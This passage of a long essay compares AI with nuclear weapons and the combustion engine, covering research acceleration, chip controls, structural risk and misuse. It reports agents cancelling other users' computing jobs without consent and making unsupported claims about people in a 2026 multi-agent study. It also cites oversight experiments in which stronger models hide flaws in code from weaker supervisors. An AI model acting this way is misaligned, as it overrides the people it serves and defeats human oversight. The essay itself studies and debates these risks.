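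Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. This raised the share of simulations in which choosing better research is enough on its own to cause runaway progress from 51 to 88 per cent. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the trend would make progress self-sustaining under most plausible assumptions, but only if AI directed every experiment and no research money went to humans. Jaffe and Sherburn describe both results as naive extrapolations.

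The most direct evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the team analysed the tests, and the figure fell to 1.4 when the team included models from other companies. METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative.

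To double the pace of progress, researchers must work much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that progress also depends on chips for training models and testing ideas, and that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers would have to work about ten times as fast for progress to double. Staff there have informally reported a speedup of about 12 times.

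METR's findings changed some forecasts greatly. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put fully automated coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Eleven months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated from METR's figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. The chance of that had been less than 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of their model. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

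AI can speed up research without making it self-sustaining. If physicists put a steady source of neutrons inside a reactor with a multiplication factor of 0.5, the reaction doubles the number of neutrons but never runs away. AI could similarly double the pace of research while growth in chips and staff still drives it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is 60 per cent as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself. By the same arithmetic, feedback of that strength would eventually make software progress about two and a half times as fast, which is compatible with what METR found. The evidence from late 2026 therefore strongly suggests that AI is speeding up AI research, but it leaves open whether the process could run by itself. Unlike Fermi, who knew his reactor's multiplication factor to several decimal places, economists can't yet tell whether the factor for AI research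 is nearer to 0.5 or 2.5.

The parallel is also about speed rather than harm. A bomb's chain reaction kills people, but faster AI research hurts nobody until someone misuses the results or a system does something its developers didn't intend. Eth and Davidson worry that dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them, and that safeguards designed for one generation of AI would soon be out of date.

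### The calculation about igniting the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project scientists' worry about igniting the atmosphere was also about a runaway process. At a meeting of theorists in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Teller suggested that a bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. This would release more heat and fuse more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe, another physicist at the meeting, soon found that some of Teller's assumptions were wrong.

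Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the detailed argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a report from 1946, the year after the first nuclear test. Burning could spread through the air only if fusion produced energy faster than the hot air radiated it away, much as a chain reaction can grow only if each reaction triggers more than one other on average. Konopinski and colleagues made assumptions that favoured ignition and still found that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it, by a factor of about 1.6 in the worst case. They nevertheless called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and the experimental data were poor.

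A more famous figure comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 interview with Arthur Compton, the physicist who had led the project's laboratory in Chicago. By Buck's account, Compton had decided to stop work on the bomb if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculations then gave a slightly lower figure. Bethe rejected this story and said the physicists had shown ignition to be impossible. The 1946 report compares energy gains with losses and doesn't give a probability.

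In May 2025 Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns for AI safety, proposed that AI companies calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent system. His own estimate was above 90 per cent if companies keep racing each other. It drew on *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which he wrote with Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni. They had weaker language models supervise stronger ones in several games. When the stronger model was far ahead, they estimated, even well-arranged supervision would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in a debate and only 10 per cent of the time when the stronger model was hiding a flaw in computer code.

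These experiments are useful, but a game about hidden code is far from enough to estimate the probability of losing control of AI. The physicists of 1942 knew which reaction they were worried about and could calculate the most energy it could release. Even so, physicists could overlook a reaction, as they did before the Castle Bravo test. AI researchers have no theory for calculating a comparable limit, so two companies could reach very different figures from equally reasonable assumptions. But Tegmark's proposal would at least force companies to publish their assumptions and to say, before they knew the result, how much risk they would accept, as Compton reportedly did.

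### Who compares AI to the bomb?

Tegmark uses the bomb as an example of scientists checking for disaster in advance, but others have compared it to AI for different reasons. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it. The statement is about how seriously to take the risk, and it would make sense even if AI and nuclear weapons had nothing else in common.

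Hassabis and Altman have also cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as a guide to how the world could oversee AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) report in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that Hassabis mentioned the agency when an interviewer asked about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the design of the bomb. For this comparison to hold, AI must be as serious as the bomb and must also involve something that inspectors can check.

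Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Siegler objects in *AI Am Become Death* that this comparison treats the chips as the weapon, when it was supposed to be about AI. A more accurate comparison for the chips would be enriched uranium, the ingredient that states try to keep from each other.

Elon Musk said in 2014 that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and a year later he helped found OpenAI, which planned to share its research openly. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander saw a contradiction in this. In *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), he imagined worried citizens in the 1920s inventing a bomb that needed only Model T Ford parts and no uranium, then posting the instructions to every household so that no country could monopolise it. The bomb tended to go off by accident and destroy half the planet, and within a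 week the whole planet was gone. Alexander concluded that if AI really was that dangerous, developers shouldn't give it away.

### One use or thousands

Horowitz, a political scientist, and Kahn, an analyst of military technology, think the nuclear comparison misleads people because AI has far more uses, needs no scarce ingredient that states can withhold, and gains value gradually. They are right about the uses. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is as a weapon. AI is a general-purpose technology, and most of its uses, even in armies, will probably have little to do with firing weapons. Siegler makes a similar point by asking what the positive use of an atomic bomb would be.

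Quillette's *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds*, an essay that defends building both technologies, offers a contested answer to Siegler's question by crediting nuclear weapons with preventing another world war for eighty years. If that is right, the bomb has been useful because nobody fired it. The essay also accepts that the danger never goes away, so the benefit depends on continued luck.

A technology's many harmless uses don't make its worst use less harmful. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. Similarly, if an AI model could help someone make a dangerous germ, the danger would remain even if most people used the model to write emails. Horowitz and Kahn say such dangers are uncertain but worth taking seriously, and they compare AI's help to that of additional physicists with doctorates, whom no government regulates like weapons. But a doctorate takes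 years, while anyone with enough computers can run thousands of copies of a model at once.

Controls on AI would affect many more legitimate users than controls on the atomic bomb, because AI has a wider range of uses. Governments could keep highly enriched uranium away from almost everyone because almost nobody needed it. Restricting a general AI model to prevent its worst use would also take it away from hospitals, schools and software firms.

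### Uranium and chips

An excludable input is a scarce ingredient whose holders can stop others from building the technology. The bomb has one, because it needs either enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and bomb-makers usually want about 90 per cent. Separating uranium-235 from the rest is very hard because the two forms are chemically almost identical. Plutonium has to be made in a reactor. The Manhattan Project spent more than four-fifths of its money on the sites that produced these materials, and about 4 per cent on the laboratory that designed the bombs.

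Even for beginners, designing an atomic bomb was easier than getting the uranium or plutonium, and a design is no threat without that material. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory hired a few physicists with new doctorates and no access to secrets, and asked them to design a bomb. They produced a workable design in about two and a half years.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no equivalent of uranium, and that computer chips are only the nearest thing. But the supply of advanced chips is highly concentrated. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of them, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. The American firm NVIDIA designs the most popular ones. The Dutch government has blocked sales of ASML's most advanced machines to China since 2019. This seems at least as narrow a bottleneck as uranium, which many countries mine.

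But chips are easier to smuggle than a bomb's worth of uranium. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024. Horowitz and Kahn also expect Chinese firms to catch up eventually. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the kind of machine that ASML won't sell to China, although it had not yet made working chips.

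A deeper problem is that the number of chips needed for a given result keeps falling as AI researchers work to reduce it. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing required to train a model to the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years. A bare sphere of uranium needs 50 kilograms to sustain a reaction, and physics fixes that amount. If it had fallen by the same factor, it would be about 70 grams.

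A finished model is also much easier to copy than a bomb. Soviet spies stole the design of the Nagasaki bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce its own plutonium before its first test in 1949. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training an AI that is a better researcher than any human, and maybe its weights too.

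Often nobody has to steal a model, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of theirs for anyone to download. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 per cent of downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Alibaba's model for customer service because it was good, fast and cheap. By late 2026 the best downloadable models were Chinese and some months behind the best American ones. Jaffe and Sherburn left three Chinese models out of their trend for leading models because those models were not at the frontier.

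So access to chips may determine who has the best AI, or who can run millions of copies, but it doesn't prevent others from having quite good AI. Harms that require only last year's AI abilities are already close to Alexander's Model T bomb, because no government controls the ingredients. Chips are still an obstacle to harms that only the most advanced systems could cause, and restricting them might delay those harms. The length of the delay depends partly on whether AI can keep improving its own software on a fixed stock of chips. If it can, limits on chips will matter less and less, but if research needs ever more chips for experiments, they will be more like uranium. It would be inconsistent to assume that AI will soon improve explosively without more hardware and also that controlling hardware will be enough to contain it.

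### All or nothing?

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas AI's value increases gradually with its quality. In this respect, they think AI is like aircraft carriers, combustion engines or electricity. They cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a sign of how much the first bomb matters.

They somewhat exaggerate how all-or-nothing the bomb is. The superpowers didn't stop at a few warheads each, and China, which kept a small arsenal for decades, had at least 600 warheads by January 2025. More and better weapons made it more likely that some would survive a surprise attack. Still, going from no warheads to one is a much larger step than any in AI so far, and a country whose AI is a year behind can do most of what the leader can.

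That could change if AI research began to accelerate by itself, and Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. In the example of AI systems writing papers, suppose one country starts two months before another. After two months, its software is twice as efficient as its rival's. If each doubling takes less time than the last, then just after six months the leader has completed five doublings and the follower two, so the leader's software is eight times as efficient. If each doubling takes longer than the last, the follower is never more than one doubling behind.

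In June 2025, Horowitz and Kahn called superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven concept, and it was reasonable then to treat it as a remote exception. That is harder after METR's findings at Anthropic, even though nobody has shown that progress is self-sustaining. A small lead also has to stay secret to become decisive. The United States had the bomb to itself for only four years, and a rival who could copy the leader's model would catch up much sooner.

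## Is AI like the internal combustion engine?

Carl Benz patented a car with an internal combustion engine in 1886, and similar engines soon drove lorries, tractors, aircraft and tanks. The United States had about 8,000 registered cars in 1900 and 23 million in 1930. Engines became part of daily life, unlike atomic bombs, which few people have ever handled. People who compare AI with the engine usually expect AI to do damage as engines have, through everyday use that is worthwhile for each user.

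### The damage from engines

| Harm | One measure of it | What triggers it | First serious warning | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road deaths | About 1.19 million in 2021 (World Health Organization) | Mistakes in ordinary driving | 1890s | Safer cars and roads, under US federal law from 1966 |
| Lead in petrol | Harmful childhood exposure for half of the Americans alive in 2015 | Ordinary driving | 1920s | Worldwide phase-out, complete in 2021 |
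| Other exhaust pollution | About 385,000 early deaths in 2015, including from ships and machinery | Ordinary use | Early 1950s | Catalytic converters, in the US from 1975 |
| Carbon dioxide | Road vehicles' share of energy emissions in 2022: about a sixth | Ordinary driving | 1938 | A climate treaty in 1992, and electric cars; far from complete |
| Mechanised war | About 100,000 deaths in Tokyo in one night in March 1945 | Military orders | 1916 | Treaty limits on bombing cities, 1977 |
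| Loss of work for horses | From about 26 million American horses and mules in the late 1910s to 3 million in 1960 | Ordinary use of cars, lorries and tractors | 1910s | None |

Of these harms, only mechanised war involved an intention to hurt anyone. Most crashes involve a mistake, but in a country with millions of drivers, some are certain to make one. The remaining harms can happen without anyone making a mistake.

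People dealt with crashes better than with most of the other harms, probably because crashes were so obvious. American deaths per mile driven fell by more than 90 per cent between 1921 and 2021. Smog was harder to understand. When it first blanketed Los Angeles in 1943, residents blamed a rubber factory, and almost a decade passed before the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit showed that sunlight was turning exhaust fumes into ozone. In 1938 the British engineer Guy Callendar calculated that burning fuel was already warming the planet, but he thought the warming would benefit people.

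The engine could also do concentrated harm. Aircraft with piston engines firebombed Tokyo, killing about as many people as the atomic bomb did at Hiroshima. Engines also let German tanks and lorries break through in France in 1940, although most of the German army still relied on horses.

### Ninety-eight years of leaded petrol

In early engines the fuel often exploded too soon, which made them knock and lose power. Midgley discovered in 1921 that a little tetraethyl lead in the petrol prevented this, and a filling station in Dayton, Ohio, began selling the mixture in February 1923. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Ethanol also prevented knock, but General Motors couldn't patent it.

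In October 1924 five workers died at a New Jersey refinery that made the additive, some of them after violent hallucinations. The makers suspended sales the next year while a government panel investigated. The panel examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, over a few months and found no good reason for a ban. It warned that longer exposure might still cause chronic disease and recommended further public research. Congress never paid for it, so industry-funded scientists did most of the research for the next four decades.

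The challenge came from an outsider, the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had been measuring lead in rocks to work out the age of the Earth when contamination kept spoiling his samples. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as was natural. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. By then American drivers were already switching to unleaded petrol, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to reduce smog. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

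This history explains why damage from ordinary use can last so long. Each driver got a smoother engine and added only a trace of lead to everyone else's air. Nobody could trace a child's low test score to a particular car, and the companies that knew most about the additive profited from it. AI could have similar side effects. For example, if a chatbot made its users slightly worse at thinking for themselves, no single conversation would reveal it, and the developer would have the best data.

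AI systems can be easier to fix than engines. Americans keep their cars for well over a decade, so cars with a better engine take years to replace the old ones, whereas a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight. But replacing a model only helps once someone has noticed the problem, and nobody can recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

### Dafoe's three perspectives

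In a 2020 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Allan Dafoe used the internal combustion engine to explain structural risk, in which many ordinary choices add up to harm. He listed urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombers and climate change as examples. In his view, we can hardly blame such harms on the carelessness or malice of any particular person or group.

Sprawl fits this description well. A family with a car can live further from work, so developers build further out and shops follow. Bus routes lose passengers and close, and then the neighbours need cars too. But calling a harm structural can excuse people who deserve blame. Leaded petrol had identifiable culprits, or at least companies that had reason to know better. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case without admitting it.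 Strategic bombing was partly structural, because once one country had bombers, its rivals felt they needed them too, but commanders still chose to burn Tokyo.

Dafoe associated the usual focus on misuse and accidents with what he called the superintelligence perspective, in which one or a few AI agents become far more capable than any human. If such agents are the danger, it makes sense to concentrate on the few groups likely to build them and on those groups' safety research.

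He described two alternatives. In the ecology perspective, many kinds of AI systems coexist, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. The economist Robin Hanson has imagined such a world, in which machine agents displace humans from the economy without any single system taking over. The third perspective treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity, so that even mundane systems could shift wealth and military power or make it cheap for a government to watch its citizens.

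The three perspectives are compatible, and the last two don't necessarily imply a smaller danger. For instance, AI that sifts satellite images and data from undersea sensors could make missiles and submarines easier to find. That would bring the world closer to the safe first strike in Bostrom's classification, even if no AI system were very clever. Dafoe calls this kind of change an existential risk factor, because it makes a catastrophe more likely without causing one by itself. He compares it to smoking. A policy that reduces smoking can prevent more cancer deaths than better chemotherapy would.

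### A test with many agents

Agents working for different people now share calendars, budgets and computer code, so researchers can test part of the ecology perspective. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in which several users wanted something from the same limited resource. In some runs, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. In others, a single coordinator agent served all the users. Both setups used the same AI models, which could handle each request on its own.

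In one setting, between four and sixteen researchers had jobs to run overnight on a computing budget too small for all the jobs. A coordinator using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result on average, while a team of Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent. The problem in the larger teams was mostly that agents did nothing or left work unfinished. With another model, Claude Sonnet 5, 66 per cent of the agents took any action in teams of four, but only 10 per cent did in teams of sixteen.

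In a second setting, urgent patients needed appointments at a clinic that was already full, and the facts about some of them arrived over several calls. In 80 per cent of the cases where the Opus 5 teams failed to book such a patient in time, one agent had all the facts by the end. In a third setting, one person in a group booking or meal order had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Somebody almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in roughly a third to a half of the runs, depending on the model, that agent had not yet received the message when it paid.

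Some agents behaved badly, but their faults don't explain the whole gap. In the computing setting, agents using OpenAI's GPT models or Alibaba's Qwen cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. In the group orders, agents overrode someone's request in most runs, and Claude agents often made unsupported claims about people. Yet Opus 5 never took over another user's job in the computing setting, and its teams still did less than half as well as the coordinator. Runs with takeovers also tended to score higher than those without, perhaps because at least some agent was setting priorities.

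This is good evidence that a group of AI agents can do badly without any of them trying to cause harm. It is weaker evidence about catastrophes, since the losses were things like unfinished computing jobs and unwanted meals. The problems were also much easier to fix than leaded petrol. Three extra instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success at the clinic from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3 per cent. For the group orders, the most useful single change was to block payment until the agent had read its messages. But the experimenters controlled the whole system. As Paliskara and colleagues point out, there may be nobody to appoint a team leader when agents from different companies meet.

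### How electricity changed war

Structural effects can be large as well as hard to predict. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) examines how electricity changed armies and navies from the 1870s to the Second World War. It argues that scholars of military innovation have paid too much attention to particular weapons, such as nuclear bombs and aircraft carriers, and too little to general-purpose technologies.

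Many people at the time expected an electrical superweapon. One writer in 1896 predicted electric rays of destruction, and the inventor of the Gatling gun imagined a machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. Electricity instead gave militaries searchlights, telegraphs, radio and a way to fire all of a ship's guns together. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who did more than almost anyone to electrify the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever", but by the First World War ships could hardly operate without it.

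These uses took decades to spread. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900, and the German air force was fully equipped with radio in 1938. The US Navy took about 15 years to adopt radio properly, partly because captains who were used to making their own decisions at sea didn't want orders from the shore. Submarines, which had few uses besides sinking ships, spread much faster. The first modern one entered service in 1900, and every leading navy had a substantial submarine fleet by 1913.

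Electricity also helped armies indirectly, by powering factories. Electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began, and four years later its factories were making 30,000 a year. Ding and Dafoe say cheap electricity played a large part in such increases, though a country at war would have built many more aircraft anyway.

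They conclude that a general-purpose technology favours countries with a strong civilian industry in it. Russia was the first to jam enemy radio in battle, in 1904, but had too few electrical firms and engineers to build on this. The history of electricity suggests that a weaker army may get the same device and still lack the engineers, factories and habits that make it useful. This casts doubt on Horowitz's 2018 suggestion that commercial AI might spread quickly between armies and narrow the gap between strong and weak countries. But electricity is a single case, and an AI model can provide some of the expertise that Russia lacked.

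If AI follows the pattern of electricity, its largest effect on war may come through logistics, communications and weapons production. Autonomous weapons get most of the attention, but they could turn out to be as unimportant as electric ray weapons were, or at least only a small part of AI's effect on war.

### AI as normal technology

The delays in Ding and Dafoe's history are central to the best-known case for treating AI like earlier technologies. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, because a new technology has to pass through several stages, each with its own speed limit.

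The first stage is invention, such as a new kind of language model, and it can be very fast. The second is innovation, when companies turn the invention into products. A model that usually gives the right answer may still be too unreliable to sell for serious work. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the developer's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Developers often can't find such faults without trying the product in the real world, and they have to do that slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A program called AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, because engineers had to make them reasonably safe before letting them gather experience on busier roads.

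After that the technology has to spread, which economists call diffusion. People first learn what the product is good for and where it fails. Then companies, professions and sometimes laws have to change. In the theory, as described by the technology publisher O'Reilly, this last stage is the slowest. The standard example is the electrification of factories. Replacing the central steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy, because the old shafts and belts still carried the power to every machine. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. American industry didn't get the full benefit until the 1920s, about forty years after the first practical generators.

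In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. Governments, firms and users therefore have many chances to intervene, and can worry less about how fast the models improve. This would be true even if AI began to improve itself, because a better model can't rewrite a hospital's procedures or finish a drug trial early.

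The economist Amar Bhidé had made a similar case in Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI* in 2024, arguing that AI was less like nuclear weapons than like steam engines, mobile phones or mRNA vaccines, which developed gradually through the efforts of a great many people. The vaccines are an awkward example because they show that a technology can take a long time to develop and then spread very quickly. Researchers worked on the technique for decades, but once the first covid vaccines were ready, people received billions of doses within about a year.

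A "normal" technology can still be harmful and unpredictable. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the social effects of cars and social media surprised almost everyone, and that AI's effects are already doing the same. Few people foresaw the popularity of AI companions or the delusions that some users developed after chatbots kept agreeing with them. Many people predicted that AI would soon manipulate elections on a large scale, but as of September 2025 that hadn't happened.

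This unpredictability makes slow diffusion less reassuring, because people may not know what to do with the time it gives them. The makers of leaded petrol received a public warning within two years of the first sale, but the world took another 96 years to stop selling it for cars.

Some harms don't depend on diffusion. If a model could help someone make a dangerous germ, that one person could do the harm even if most hospitals were still deciding whether to use AI for paperwork. The stages are a good account of harms that grow with the number of users, like those of the engine, but not of harms that a single user can cause.

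### The position in November 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have since put more emphasis on how powerful AI may become. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a new research organisation and described its outlook with a chart. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the obstacles to that transformation.

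Kapoor and colleagues want to take both AI's potential and the obstacles to realizing it seriously. They think many AI chief executives take the potential seriously but the obstacles lightly. They put some of the industry's strongest critics in the same group, because these critics also expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles, and so concentrate on slowing AI down. A third group takes the obstacles seriously but the potential lightly, treating existing professions and rules as fixed and wanting AI to fit around them.

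Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to explain the difference. An enthusiast might say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease. A sceptic might reply that AI can speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. They agree with the sceptic about the trials, then ask how to make testing faster, for instance by simulating more of it on computers. They also want society to become better at absorbing shocks from AI, since they expect very capable models to remain widely available.

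In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that researchers were nowhere close to AI that improves itself. Their new organisation plans to measure progress towards it. They still doubt the most dramatic forecasts, because these rely on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and they think AI is much weaker at open-ended work. When they had AI agents write complete research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. Jaffe and Sherburn's study supports their doubts, since it found no real inventions by AI models. But METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI can greatly speed up research before it can do all of it, so the rejections are only mildly reassuring.

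### How fast is AI spreading?

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is the fullest reply to the original essay. It objects that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, such as courts and hospitals buying official prediction software, when the most aggressive users set the pace. While hospitals were still failing to get a good sepsis program, 76 per cent of doctors in one study were using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. In another study, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year, many of them without waiting for their employers' approval. A language model is easy to adopt because people can deal with it much as they would with an assistant, whereas electric motors were of little use until owners rebuilt their factories.

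Surveys of AI use vary too much to rely on a single figure, as the gap between the Census Bureau's and McKinsey's numbers shows. The two sides even draw opposite conclusions from the same survey, which found that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, within two years of the first popular product. Personal computers had taken three years to reach 20 per cent. But AI assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours, so Narayanan and Kapoor think it may have spread more slowly than the computer, measured by how much people used it.

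The AI Futures Project doubts that hours of use are the right measure, since a government official could take a disastrous policy from a chatbot in five minutes. That objection is fair when the concern is harm, but hours are more informative about economic growth. By the end of 2025, far more American workers had tried AI than used it daily, which suggests that AI was spreading quickly but had not yet changed most people's jobs much.

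The group's stronger argument is about who needs to adopt AI for it to become dangerous. In its scenarios, these are mainly AI companies, governments and armies. AI companies know their own products, face little regulation and can use a new model on the day they finish it, so they avoid almost all the obstacles that slow down a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that even a much better model has to leave the company before it affects anyone, and then it meets the usual obstacles. This answer assumes that the company keeps control of the model and that society will insist on caution. The AI Futures Project offers a counterexample to the second assumption. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI updated its chatbot Grok on the social network X, and the chatbot began calling itself "MechaHitler". After a short suspension, millions of people went back to asking it questions.

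*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, accepts that AI may spread slowly but denies that this makes it normal. Slow adoption reflects how institutions work, and a technology that takes fifty years to spread can still change everything. The essay objects to comparing AI to electricity because earlier technologies helped people carry out their own ideas, while AI can do some of the thinking itself.

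### Humans and horses

The internal combustion engine replaced one kind of worker, the horse, almost completely. For most of the nineteenth century, machines had increased the demand for horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, while railways spread across the country, because steam trains couldn't deliver goods to the door and horses had to haul them to and from the station. The internal combustion engine was small enough to go wherever a horse could, so it could do the same work. The change took decades. American farms had about 1,000 tractors in 1910, about 250,000 in 1920 and more than two million by 1945.

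The economist Wassily Leontief warned in 1983 that human workers might be replaced as horses were. Dafoe makes the related point that workers have gained from two centuries of new technology, but arguably only because the new machines required their labor, which may not last. Chess shows how people could stop being needed. After a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, he promoted a form of the game in which a human and a computer play as a team. For years such teams could beat the best computers, but by about 2013, according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the human no longer added anything.

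Economists often reply with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if AI were better at every job, it would make sense to use the limited supply of AI where its lead was greatest and leave other work to people. The principle is sound, but it doesn't guarantee a decent wage. If a machine can do a day's work for ten dollars, employers have little reason to pay a person more for it. In 1930 a horse could still pull a plough as well as ever, but its work had to be worth the cost of its feed. Around 1915, American horses and mules had been eating the produce of about a quarter of the country's cropland. Farmers stopped breeding them once tractors were cheaper.

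Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to still have jobs, but as AI takes over particular tasks, more of their work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at tasks such as forecasting political events. They regard chess as an exception because a computer's speed is such an advantage there. The economist Alex Imas has argued that other work may survive because customers want a human to do it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that people once felt the same way about live performers, but now spend about twenty times as much on film and television as on the theatre.

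The comparison with horses overlooks people's ability to vote, go on strike and own shares. People who own part of the AI economy could become richer even if nobody wanted to hire them, and voters could tax it to support everyone else, at least while they still had the influence to do so. But most people live mainly on what they earn from work, so their share of the profits would depend on a political decision that nobody has yet made.

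## What would AI's own way of doing harm be?

AI has even more uses than the combustion engine, and in most of them it does work that used to require a trained person. Once one system can do the work, its owner can run as many copies as there are chips for. That work increasingly includes scientific research and engineering, so AI can do some of the inventing of new technologies itself.

This suggests two ways AI could be catastrophic without having a will of its own. It could help a small group make something terrible, or it could take over so much work that nobody needs most people any more.

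### Nielsen's argument

The physicist Michael Nielsen made the case for the first danger in a 2025 talk. He had written a book on neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, and attended OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015, but he stopped working on them and came to fear their long-run effects. His argument assumes that someone will build superintelligence, and it has four premises:

1. A deep understanding of nature is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge helps people to do good and to do harm.
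2. AI makes expertise cheap and easy to copy.
3. There may be some technology that is cheap, easy to make and capable of killing most of humanity. Nielsen calls this a "recipe for ruin".
4. Making one AI system safe doesn't stop other people from building systems without the same limits.

If all four are true, a small group could eventually get hold of such a technology. Nielsen also thinks an AI system might pursue aims that nobody gave it, but he treats this as a special case of too much destructive power. He had argued in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that a perfectly obedient system could do enormous damage if it obeyed a dictator or a doomsday cult.

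Rough arithmetic shows how the premises combine. Suppose that 10,000 specialists know how to make some ruinous weapon, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of wanting to use it in a given year. The chance that somebody uses it that year would be about 1 per cent. If AI made the weapon easy enough for a million people to make, like the nuclear bombs in Bostrom's example, the chance would be about 63 per cent. If nine out of ten AI companies refused to help, the figure would hardly fall, because an attacker could go to the tenth.

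The dual-use premise has the most historical support. Nielsen's example is quantum mechanics, which contributed to modern electronics and medicine but also to nuclear weapons. Haber's ammonia, which went into both fertiliser and explosives, is an equally good example. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1955 that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". But knowledge isn't always enough to do harm. The young physicists who designed a workable atomic bomb in the 1960s had no uranium or plutonium to build it with.

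### AI and computer security

The best evidence that AI makes expertise easier to obtain comes from cryptography, the mathematics of the codes that protect bank transfers and private messages. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures. These signatures prove that a message or software update comes from its supposed sender. HAWK was designed to resist future quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review.

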